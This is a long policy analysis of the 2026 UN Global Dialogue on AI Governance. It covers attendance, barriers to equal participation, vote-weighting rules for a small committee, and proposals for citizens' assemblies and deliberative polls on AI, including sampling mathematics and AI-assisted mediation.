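Governments were the only group whose submissions gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning the skills, institutions and computing power a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. An organiser who counted every submission equally would therefore probably open with safety, while counting only governments' submissions would put capacity-building first.

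Both ways of counting are biased. Counting every submission equally favours organisations with staff who can write them. Counting only governments leaves out many of the people who document harm, and treats a ministry's priorities as those of the country's population. The published ranking also combines all governments. Most UN members are developing countries, so the result could easily hide a group of richer governments that put safety first.

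The two priorities conflict less than the ranking suggests. For example, if developers must report serious incidents, a health ministry with nobody able to investigate a faulty diagnostic model gets little from the reports. For that ministry, training investigators is safety policy. A single session on what such a ministry needs would serve both camps, while two separate sessions make it easier for each camp to attend only its own.

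Aneja and Gupta, who work at the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, object to the order of the themes. In their view, putting opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights assumes that more AI is good for poor countries and that the only problem is getting it to them. They have a point about the assumption. But the governments of many of those countries asked for capacity-building themselves, and an organiser who overrode them in the name of their citizens would need strong evidence of what the citizens want. (A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery, is one way to get some.)

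A sensible rule for New York would be to publish the rankings by region and type of participant before fixing the agenda, and to explain any departure from them. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar request from participants in a workshop held straight after the Geneva session, who repeatedly asked for more openness about how the agenda is set.

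### Who came to Geneva

Published attendance figures differ. The co-chairs' summary gives over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal commentary from October, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) also uses the higher figure in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

The higher figure counts registrations. In his closing speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Tammsaar cited more than 4,200 registered participants from 1,800 entities and nearly 170 member states. The lower figure, published two months later, seems to count people who took part. The Global Network Initiative's account of a talk by the co-chairs gives a third figure, 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, without explaining what it covers. This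 may have been an early count.

If the first two figures are comparable, over a quarter of the people who registered did not take part. Only a handful of governments dropped out between the two counts, but the number of organisations fell from 1,800 to a little over 1,000. Definitions may partly explain that gap, since the 1,800 entities may include government bodies. But small charities in cities like Dhaka or Lagos also often can't send people to Geneva, as ministries usually can.

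At least 30 UN members sent no delegation at all.

### Why an equal seat does not give an equal voice

There is a serious case for giving every country an equal seat. Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* says that many of the countries behind the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, because no other platform lets every country help shape the rules. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* makes the same case from Asia and the Pacific, where AI systems are arriving faster than the means to evaluate or challenge them. But a seat only gives a country the right to speak, and six practical things decide how far it can use that right.

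The General Assembly left travel support to voluntary, publicly declared contributions. The United Nations lists four contributors for Geneva: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and one government body, the Slovak foreign ministry. A larger travel fund would help, especially if donors paid in before registration opened, because organisations can't plan for July if they only learn of their grants in June.

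In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked the secretariat to help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South. The 2027 session is in New York, so American consulates will decide the visa applications. The secretariat should send invitation letters months ahead, keep a record of refusals, and offer anyone refused a visa a remote speaking slot as long as the one they lost.

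The UN works in six official languages, and many delegates speak none of them as a first language. Interpreters in the main hall solve only part of the problem, because much of the bargaining over wording happens in side rooms and in drafts circulated by email, often in English and at short notice. The remedy is to interpret the thematic discussions and consultations as well, and to allow time to translate each draft before asking for comments.

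The organisers ran no more than two thematic discussions at once, partly to help small delegations. Even so, the sessions on opportunities and on the AI divide were held at the same hour on Monday afternoon, so a lone delegate had to miss one. There were also 59 side events, and the AI for Good summit opened in the same building on the Dialogue's second day. Running the four themes one after another would avoid the clash but make the sessions shorter. Neighbouring states can also divide the sessions between them and share notes.

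A small mission can still have influence. López described the Estonian and Salvadoran missions, which ran the whole process, as quite small. But Tammsaar said that their teams had worked on it for 249 days, which is every day from the appointment to the closing ceremony. Few small missions could commit that much time and still follow anything else.

A diplomat who covers AI along with fisheries and disarmament can't easily tell whether a company's claim about model testing is true. Camelli and de Mooij warn that smaller states may have to negotiate with firms as well as governments, and that the firms' technical advantage gives them political influence. Independent experts on call during the session, short briefings beforehand and a rule that every speaker declares an employer would help. In the longer run, countries need their own technical staff. In Geneva, Namibia's information minister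 asked for help turning global principles into national laws and institutions.

**Speaking time.** The United Nations timetable gave governments a two-hour plenary segment on Monday morning. Another segment, of an hour and a half, followed on Tuesday afternoon, when the chair continued through Monday's list of speakers. If all 163 delegations had shared those three and a half hours equally, each would have had 77 seconds. At the closing ceremony, López quoted a small country's representative as saying that they were there "not to be a footnote", and said she hoped for more time to listen to all the speakers.

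Group statements save time, but they can leave out a member's position. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Uruguay belongs to that group, yet its own statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law. A better way to save time is a strict two-minute limit for all speakers, including presidents, with written statements online for those who want to say more.

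Organised groups face most of the same barriers, and some of their own. The five coalitions found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little part in the Dialogue and that stakeholders had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked the secretariat to confirm speakers explicitly and to make any change to a panel at least two weeks before the event. They also wanted attendees who don't get to speak to have another way to contribute.

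### Counting who spoke

Attendance is the easiest thing to count and the least informative. The UN offers automatic transcripts of the sessions in machine-readable form, so a student with a laptop could measure a good deal more within a week or two. (Someone would have to check the names by hand, since the software at one point turned the WSIS Forum into the "Wissensforum".) A useful count for New York would cover:

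- delegations and organisations that took the floor, out of those that arrived and those that registered;
- minutes of speech by region, national income and type of organisation, with plenary and thematic discussions shown separately;
- finer categories than the four on the United Nations registration page for Geneva, which were government, private sector, academia and "others";
- speakers who lost their place because of a visa, a lack of money or a late change to the programme;
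- the language each person spoke, and whether that room had interpreters;
- interventions that answered an earlier speaker's argument;
- proposals from each group that reached the co-chairs' summary, and reasons for leaving out the rest.

The last two are the hardest to code, and two readers will disagree about some cases, but they are also the closest to what deliberation means. A charity might speak for ten minutes without affecting anything, while a written comment from an island state might change a definition.

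### Voting weights in a smaller committee

Plenary time is so short that a small group will probably draft whatever the Dialogue agrees on. The General Assembly's resolution doesn't provide for a steering committee, but the co-chairs could consult one informally. Its members would need a rule for settling disagreements.

Suppose the committee's four members are India, the United States, Estonia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The table shows each country's share of the votes under three rules, using rounded UN population estimates for 2026.

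| Country | Population | One state, one vote | Proportional to population | Square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 million | 25% | 81% | 66% |
| United States | 349 million | 25% | 19% | 32% |
| Estonia | 1.3 million | 25% | 0.07% | 2% |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 47,000 | 25% | 0.003% | 0.4% |

Giving each state one vote protects the independence of states, since no country has to accept a rule because its neighbour has more people. The drawback is that one resident of Saint Kitts and Nevis counts for as much as about 31,000 residents of India.

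Allocating votes in proportion to population treats people equally, since everyone counts once wherever they live, but it leaves small countries such as Estonia and Saint Kitts and Nevis with almost no influence.

The British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose published the square-root rule in 1946. It aims to give each person an equal chance of affecting the outcome. Suppose a country of *n* people settles its position by majority vote and everyone votes independently, as if by tossing a coin. The chance that one person's vote tips the result is then about √(2/(π*n*)), or roughly 1 in 48,000 for someone in India and 1 in 270 for someone in Saint Kitts and Nevis. The voter in Saint Kitts and Nevis is therefore 177 times as likely to be decisive at home. To even this out, India should have 177 times as much influence on the committee as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which is the ratio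 of the square roots of their populations.

The coin-toss assumption is false, because people vote in blocs and almost no government sets its position on AI by referendum. Even without Penrose's derivation, the rule is a reasonable compromise between giving every state equal weight and weighting states by population.

Vote weights can also mislead, because a member's share of the votes can differ from its share of the power. If a simple majority of votes is enough, India decides everything alone under both population rules. If the committee instead uses square-root weights and requires two thirds of the votes, India needs the support of either the United States or Estonia. Those two therefore have equal power, although the United States has 32 per cent of the votes and Estonia has 2 per cent. The vote of Saint Kitts and Nevis never changes the result. These gaps between votes and power shrink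 as the number of members grows. Across all 193 UN members, India would have about 5 per cent of the votes under the square-root rule and nearly 18 per cent under proportionality, both far from a majority.

A double majority takes account of both states and people. The EU's Council usually requires the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the four-country committee required the support of three members and a majority of the four countries' combined population, India could block a text but could not pass one alone.

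Equal votes are probably good enough for a body like the Dialogue, which can't bind anyone. Giving small states too much weight does little damage when the body only gives advice, and leaving them out would remove the forum's main advantage. The case for weighting votes by population gets stronger as a body gains powers such as ordering a developer to stop training a model. Under either rule, seats on a small committee should rotate within regions, and the committee should publish its drafts so that other members can object in time.

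### Three ways to reach a result

The Dialogue's default product is a summary written by its co-chairs. The United Nations says this format is deliberate, so that every country can take part on an equal footing without the constraints of a negotiation. No government can veto a sentence, and the co-chairs can record disagreement openly. The weakness is that no government has agreed to anything in the summary. A summary has failed if governments on both sides of a dispute quote it in support and neither changes what it does.

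Governments that have argued over each line of a negotiated text find it harder to disown, and officials at home can cite it. But negotiation takes time, and under consensus the most reluctant government has the most influence. Observers can often predict a weak result by comparing drafts, because "will" changes to "should" and then to "may consider", and the dates disappear.

The remaining option is for willing states and organisations to make commitments without waiting for everyone else. By July, an online Partnerships Hub linked to the Dialogue displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. Some of this work is concrete. A Senegalese university researcher told the session that training centres from every region had drawn up a framework within a few months for cooperating on skills, access to computing power and support for national strategies. The danger is that organisations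 will announce programmes they were already running, so it helps to ask of each entry who pays, by when, and what would not have happened otherwise. Tammsaar relayed a similar challenge to come to New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles.

Camelli and de Mooij would combine all this in a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with six annexes. One annex would set out common testing for frontier models, another would set minimum standards for AI in public administration, and a third would help countries recognise each other's rules. Governments could agree on one annex without waiting for the others. But six annexes over two sessions is a lot for a forum that doesn't formally negotiate, and governments would do better to start with one or two.

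### What the summary records

UN ODET, the UN's digital technology office, sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw convergence emerging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Deep divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
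- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

The co-chairs also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). These differences cover most of what a government would need to settle before acting.

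Any delegation would probably accept the points on promise and on working together, so agreement on them shows little. The human rights point is more informative because the opening positions were further apart. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law. But a government can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, and these governments may actually agree on protecting children.

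### Statements read past each other

Six months before the session, Camelli and de Mooij warned that the Dialogue must not shrink to two days of scripted national statements. Afterwards, a post on EJIL: Talk! remarked that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues" and examined the participants' statements for common ground. It found little on human rights or basic governance principles, and much more on wider access to AI.

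The transcript of the last afternoon supports the charge in part. The Dialogue of Dialogues was meant for exchange, and its panellists did respond to each other's points, mostly to agree. But it ended with several short speeches, and nobody asked the speakers any questions. Russia's deputy digital minister promoted two Russian language models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, the Senegalese researcher described the training centres, and a Romanian regulator referred to a diplomat from the League of Nations.

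In the Dialogue's defence, Tammsaar said that delegations in the thematic discussions had moved from abstract talk towards national agencies, legal safeguards for minors and teacher training. Aneja and Gupta criticise much else but credit the organisers with an open format that let participants suggest how the Dialogue should work. Prepared statements are also useful because they put each government's position on the written record, without which EJIL: Talk! could not have mapped the split over human rights.

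The criticism is fair for the plenaries, which had no time for anything but national statements. It is weaker for the Dialogue as a whole, but nobody has yet shown that a government changed its view because of what it heard there. An organiser could test this with little effort by asking delegations for a written position before the session and again two months later. The best way to improve the plenaries is to take national statements in writing and use the time for questions about them.

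### The lowest common denominator

The other main criticism is that a forum that needs everyone's agreement can agree only on what nobody objects to. The Center on International Cooperation, which supports the Dialogue, accepts that universality is both the source of the Dialogue's legitimacy and its greatest difficulty. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, argued in Geneva that universality gives the UN a unique advantage, and that it can serve as a reference point for smaller groups such as the G7 and G20. The UN also says that the process is cumulative, and that shared understanding should inform concrete decisions over time.

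Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and affected communities have documented many of the harms for years, and that the main challenge is no longer to open more avenues for conversation. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need deliberation from harms that already have plenty of evidence, and to set firmer expectations for companies and governments on those harms, including mandatory disclosure. They also want regional bodies with the money and mandate to shape the agenda continuously, instead of one-off consultations.

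Their distinction is useful even without the enforcement powers, which governments are unlikely to grant soon. A universal forum produces weaker results on some subjects than on others. According to EJIL: Talk!, there is a chance of real commitments on access to AI. Most governments want something similar on that subject, so they may be able to agree on fairly strong terms. They can agree on less about human rights. Organisers should therefore spend universal sessions on subjects where broad agreement would change what people do, and let smaller groups go ahead on the rest, provided they report back.

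### "Common understandings" in 2027

López and Tammsaar could publish a summary without anyone's consent. Their successors, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of getting governments to agree on the "common understandings" about priority areas that will feed into the Global Digital Compact review in September 2027. The UN General Assembly told them to draw on the Geneva summary and stakeholders' contributions.

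The wording doesn't define a common understanding, say how many areas to cover or set a voting rule, though UN practice suggests decisions will be made by consensus. The consultations are between governments, so companies and civil society can contribute, but their agreement isn't required. The resulting text will carry less weight than a treaty but more than a chairs' summary, because governments will have agreed to the words. The United States, which objects to UN authority over AI, will also have to at least tolerate the text.

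The new co-chairs took up the task on 16 October 2026 and open their session on 3 May 2027, which gives them seven weeks less than their predecessors had. But the resolution does not require them to finish in May, and they could use the session to test a draft and the summer to complete it. The five civil society coalitions urged them to consult at the Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi, which falls about midway between the two sessions.

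A common understanding on incident reporting might be four sentences long: "Governments agree that developers should report serious incidents in a comparable format. They disagree about whether the reports should be public. They ask a named body to propose a definition of 'serious' by a set date. Until then, countries that already collect reports will share what they can." This would not satisfy governments that want binding rules or those that want none, but it would give the September review something to decide. If the 2027 text instead only rewords the four convergences of 2026, the consultations will have added only signatures.

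## Including ordinary people chosen by lottery

In Geneva, governments asked for skills and computing power, while most organised groups wanted safety first. Neither could show what the people they speak for would want after hearing both arguments. To find out, organisers can choose a few dozen or a few hundred people by lottery, pay them for their time, let them question experts who disagree with each other, and ask what they recommend.

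A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people chosen by lottery to deliberate on an issue. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts over 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide. A deliberative poll is similar but usually involves more people and takes less time. Researchers survey a random sample, let its members discuss the subject in small groups, and then repeat the survey to see which opinions changed.

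The best-known global citizens' assemblies covered climate in 2021 and food in 2026. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) expected global deliberations on AI to start in early 2026, but the assembly that met then was on food. The evidence on global deliberation about AI therefore comes from smaller or much shorter trials.

### Setting the question

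According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, members of the food assembly had to say what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. "If any" let members recommend no change, though the question presupposed both goals.

An assembly on incident reporting would need the same care in wording its question. "How should governments make AI developers report incidents?" assumes that governments should require reporting. Members would be free to prefer a confidential register, or no duty at all, if they were asked "What, if anything, should AI developers have to report when their systems cause serious harm, and to whom?"

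The question also has to stay relevant while the organisers prepare. The food assembly took about six months from its first lottery to its recommendations. A question about who should be told of accidents would still be relevant after that time, unlike one about a company's latest model.

### Drawing places, then people

No register lists everyone on Earth, so a global lottery starts by choosing places. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes how an algorithm picked points on the world map in September 2025. Populous regions were more likely to be picked, and the organisers gave slightly more weight to regions threatened by climate change. Local partners looked for candidates around each point, and the organisers chose 105 members from these candidates in early January.

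An assembly on AI might draw more of its members from places with large data centres or many data-labelling workers. This is defensible if the organisers announce it in advance. But it makes the group less representative of the world's population, so they would have to reweight the results before saying what share of humanity holds a view.

Most bias probably enters during the local search. A partner organisation that recruits from its own contacts will find people who already care about its cause. Partners should instead approach addresses picked at random and record how many people refuse.

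Self-selection remains a problem even with a good register, as a trial in French-speaking Switzerland showed. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly in November 2025 and reported its recruitment figures in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who got a letter, 734 answered a survey, 177 of those were willing to attend for four days, and 40 took part.

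| | Answered the survey (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the people who only answered the survey. To correct this, the organisers used a stratified lottery, in which each volunteer's chance of selection depended on age, sex, education and politics. This reduced the share of graduates and partly corrected the shortage of right-wing members. But one fifth of the 40 members came from Jura, the smallest of the French-speaking cantons, because a few refusals and replacements can greatly change the makeup of such a small group.

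A lottery can balance only the traits that organisers measure. Nine out of ten people didn't answer the letter, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. An assembly on AI most needs to hear from those people, and adjusting for age or education won't make up for their absence. A global organiser could ask candidates how often they use AI and reserve some places for people who never do.

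### What a hundred people can represent

If every seat is drawn independently from the world's population, a country with a fraction *p* of the world's people has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting none of *n* seats. A country with 0.1 per cent of the world's people has about 8 million, roughly as many as Laos. It would have no seat in a group of 100 about 90 per cent of the time, and none in a group of 1,000 about 37 per cent of the time. Nearly half of the UN's members are that size or smaller.

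A lottery represents regions much better than individual countries. Africa has about 19 per cent of the world's population, so a draw of 100 people will almost always include a dozen or more Africans, even though most African countries will have no one in the group.

The margin of error measures how far a result may differ by chance from the population's view. When opinion is evenly split, the 95 per cent margin for *n* people is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 10 percentage points for 100 people and 3 for 1,000.

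Recruiting several people in each place makes the margin wider, because neighbours tend to think alike. Let *m* be the number of people from each place, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the opinions of two people from the same place, which is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always agree. Each person's opinion has variance σ² and covariance ρσ² with each of the *m* − 1 others, so the variance of the average for one place is (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the sample size by it gives the number of independent people who would be equally informative. The table uses ρ = 0.1 as an illustration.

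| Recruitment | Design effect | Equivalent independent sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, one per place | 1 | 100 | 9.8 points |
| 100 people, 5 in each of 20 places | 1.4 | 71 | 11.6 points |
| 1,000 people, one per place | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 people, 10 in each of 100 places | 1.9 | 526 | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 people, 50 in each of 20 places | 5.9 | 169 | 7.5 points |

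Recruiting 1,000 members in only 20 places gives about the same precision as a simple random sample of 170 people. Adding places improves precision more than adding people, although each new place needs its own host and perhaps its own translator.

These margins assume that everyone selected agrees to take part. The Swiss figures show that this is far from true, so the real uncertainty is larger, and there is no formula for calculating how much larger.

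A global assembly of about 100 people can reasonably claim to show what a very varied group concluded after hearing the evidence, and that a lopsided result is not due to chance in who was selected. If 85 per cent of 105 members support a proposal, the margin of error under ideal sampling is about 7 points, so even a bias of 20 points would leave a majority in favour. A vote of 55 to 45 is too close to support any claim about world opinion.

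Such a group also can't speak for Laos or any other single country. It can't claim public consent, because nobody elected its members and most people haven't spent 42 hours on the subject. Its conclusions show what people might think in good conditions, which can be very different from what they think now.

### Briefing, translation and voting

When evidence is disputed, assembly members need to hear the competing views. For example, in an assembly on incident reporting, experts for and against making reports public should appear together and answer the same questions. An advisory group whose members disagree on the issue should approve the speakers, and assembly members should be able to call additional ones.

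The Swiss assembly did this only in part. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised the event, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again on the second day. Members also heard two national politicians, from the Centre and the Greens, and a speaker from CH++, an outside organisation. In the exit survey, members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. That is reassuring about tone but weak evidence that the content was balanced, because members may not have known which arguments were left out. One of their 20 proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, and it names EPFL among the possible recipients. It may be a good proposal, but it would be more convincing if someone from outside EPFL had given the lectures.

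Language is the larger problem for a global assembly. Each member of the food assembly had a community host, a local person or organisation that helped with recruitment, practical matters and translation. A host who translates for a member has a good deal of influence over what the member hears and appears to say, so organisers should record the original speech and have someone else check samples of the translation. Members met in working groups arranged by time zone. This spares people from deliberating at night, but it means Colombians will seldom argue directly with Indonesians. The organisers had systems for passing views between groups.

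The Swiss members began with eight clusters of issues, merged or dropped some, and kept five. They then discussed draft proposals in plenary and voted where they had to choose. During these sessions the organisers edited the text on a large screen in front of the members, and nobody could change the wording afterwards.

The food assembly adopted 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 per cent support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). Support that high can reflect real agreement or wording too vague to oppose. At least one call was specific: three quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practice. Organisers should also publish the failed proposals and their vote counts, since readers learn more from a narrow defeat than from another near-unanimous success.

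### Securing a reply

Before the lottery, a body with power over the subject should promise in writing to answer each recommendation by a set date and give reasons for any it rejects. On incident reporting, for example, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue could promise only to discuss the proposals and record the response, while a regulator that already collects incident reports could promise to change its reporting form.

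Companies have made looser promises, which they can keep without telling anyone what they did. The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI institute agreed to take public views into account when the project ran assemblies in 2023 and 2024.

The timetable matters as much as the promise. In 2021, members of the Global Assembly on climate presented a declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but according to the assembly's summary, they did not vote on the final version until 18 December, five weeks after the conference closed. If an AI assembly drew its places this month and took as long as the one on food, it would finish in June 2027, too late for the Dialogue in New York and about when the Swiss summit opens. The September review of the Global Digital Compact is a more realistic target.

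### What the trials found

| Trial | Participants | Time each person spent | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 | 68 hours over 11 weeks | Random selection around the world |
| Global Citizens' Assembly on food, 2026 | 105 | 42 hours over 8 weeks | Lottery of places, then of people |
| Meta's forums with Stanford, 2022 and 2023 | Over 6,000, then about 1,500 | A few hours | Survey samples in selected countries |
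| Global Dialogues, 2025 | About 1,000 a round | 15 to 60 minutes | Online research panel |
| Assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Four days | Random letters, then volunteers |

The clearest change of opinion was in the food assembly, where support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points, equivalent to about 30 members. Some of those who changed their minds came from livestock farming communities. Rich Wilson, whose Iswe Foundation helped to run the assembly, writes in the Democracy Without Borders article that nobody engineered the shift. Even if he is right, the choice of experts and scenarios can influence members without anyone intending it. A second group that heard different speakers would have been a good test of this.

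In Switzerland, members on average reported a more favourable view of AI at the end of the four days. The centre's report describes the shift as statistically significant but does not give its size. The result is modest evidence against some critics' prediction that ordinary people will grow more hostile to AI the more they hear about its risks. Yet the same members also asked for a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a label for human-made work and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

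Meta ran the largest early deliberative polls with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In 2022 more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. A year later about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots, and majorities found it acceptable for a chatbot to behave like a person as long as users know it is a chatbot. Meta commissioned both forums on topics close to its own products and kept the power to decide what to do with the answers. In *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, DemocracyNext asks whether a forum can ever provide real oversight when the organisation it is meant to govern pays for it, and treats such experiments as something to build on.

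Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, see the same risk of co-option, but also a chance that industry will help pay for public input to the UN. They describe a plan for Stanford to bring together thousands of people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, this time with several companies involved. Sharing the cost should make it harder for one company to choose a question that suits it, but the companies may all want to avoid the same questions.

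The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are faster and more regular. Every other month, about 1,000 people from some 70 countries answer questions and respond to each other's views online. Participants are recruited through Prolific, a company that finds paid volunteers for research, so the sample misses people without internet access and people who would never sign up for surveys. Participants also spend an hour or less on each dialogue, which gives them very little time to change their minds. The dialogues are closer to a good opinion survey that also collects people's reasons than to a citizens' assembly.

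The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, its latest compilation, covers seven rounds with over 6,000 people. It found that 55 per cent trust AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trust the companies that make them, and that 58 per cent trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. *Democracy and AI* (2025), the project's review of the same year, gives the same 58 per cent for a different claim, that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than local representatives. Someone might well believe one claim and not the other. The review's counts also differ, at six dialogues and over 10,000 participants. Anyone quoting these figures to a government should first check the exact question in the published data.

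Effects on policy are much harder to find than changes of opinion. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) find it hard to point to any concrete impact of the 2021 assembly beyond the experience of those involved. The food assembly's calls are meant to feed into the UN climate process, with support from a coalition that includes Brazil, but their effect is not yet known. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI institutes used its findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations, but its review doesn't name any decision that changed as a result.

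### AI as translator and mediator

Human translators and facilitators are a large part of an assembly's cost, so organisers have a strong reason to use AI for this work. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. Members of small groups in Britain privately wrote their views on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised that statement, and the model revised it.

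Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The preference was modest, but the system can serve thousands of groups at once. However, participants never spoke to each other. They read a statement that took account of other people's views, which is useful for drafting but leaves out most of what happens when people with different interests have to answer each other.

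Chwalisz and colleagues base their whole assessment on that loss. They separate uses of AI that strengthen people's own abilities from uses that replace them. Live translation and captions strengthen those abilities because they let members respond to each other directly. A model that writes a member's contribution, softens an angry remark or simulates an absent group replaces them. Summaries can do either. Practitioners told the researchers that giving a group an automatic account of "what you said" puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions, whereas a rough first draft that members correct together can save time without that effect.

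The Collective Intelligence Project and Britain's AI Security Institute found that talking to a chatbot raises people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet does, so assembly members could use one for background reading between sessions with little risk. But when the project tested models before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, most gave generic, irrelevant answers to voters' practical questions, often even when the testers supplied the local context. The project also found that language models are unreliable judges, which is a good reason not to let one rank an assembly's proposals. Models have improved a lot since then, so organisers should test the current ones in every language they plan to use.

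In an assembly on AI, a company whose duties are under discussion may also supply the translation software. The risk of deliberate distortion is probably small, but members could reasonably distrust the arrangement. The organisers would remove most of this problem by running an open-weight model themselves. The Swiss members avoided the problem by deliberating without AI, and were proud of doing so. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation, so for now the organisers have to set the rules. At a minimum, they should tell members what software they use, keep the recordings, and let anyone ask for a human translator.

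### Five templates and the Citizens Track

A single assembly is only one way to bring the public into global talks. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, worked with partners on a 2024 report that set out five templates for involving citizens. The methods it discusses include these:

- **A citizens' review of a summit.** The People's Panel on AI did this at Bletchley in 2023. Over four days, members of the public followed webcasts and fringe events, questioned experts who had been at the summit, and wrote recommendations.
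- **Citizen rapporteurs.** A few people sit in the rooms where governments talk and report on what they hear. This is cheap, but a handful of people can't mirror anything.
- **Distributed dialogues.** Local groups use the same questions and materials, then send in their results.
- **Collective intelligence tools.** Large numbers of people respond to each other's views online, as in the Global Dialogues.
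- **A global citizens' assembly.** It would work much as the one on food did.

The proposed Citizens Track would connect such efforts to the UN Dialogue and the AI summits. Its sponsors published a white paper on 6 July 2026, the day the Geneva session opened. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes the central idea, the "docking point", as a fixed place in an official process where governments must hear and consider the results of public deliberation. Examples in his *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) include a slot on the main agenda and a chance to comment before the organisers set it. He also wants live links through which members of local assemblies can question officials, and a record of how public input changed the discussion.

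The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) announces a case book of more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. Because the projects asked different questions in different formats, their results can't simply be added together. A shared question and a common way of reporting results would be more useful to the Dialogue than more separate events.

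Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which need much more careful recruitment. The organisers want hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next Dialogue. But according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), the next steps had no dedicated budget at the end of July. The Swiss foreign ministry had contributed seed money. Switzerland also hosts the next AI summit, so its government is the obvious one to ask for the first docking point.

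At an early workshop, which Connected by Data summarised, some supporters said that the word "citizen" can exclude migrants and refugees, that technical language drives people away, and that they didn't fully trust the UN to pass on criticism. The first two problems are easy to fix. The lack of trust is a reason for the organisers to publish every assembly's results themselves, before anyone at the UN condenses them.

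### Global or local?

Patel and Wilson argue for a global assembly because the power to shape AI is global. A few companies and governments make the main choices, and national rules tend to come after harm has been done. On this view, a purely national assembly advises a government that has very little control over how AI is shaped.

Verhulst and Chwalisz favor local deliberation, because no global public authority can enforce what an assembly recommends. They also say global exercises produce recommendations too broad to use, such as the 2021 declaration's call for everyone to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. Local deliberation, they argue, draws on knowledge of the place, builds trust because people can see the decision makers, and can give an AI system the informal consent it needs to work well. They cite a database of 153 examples of local AI governance.

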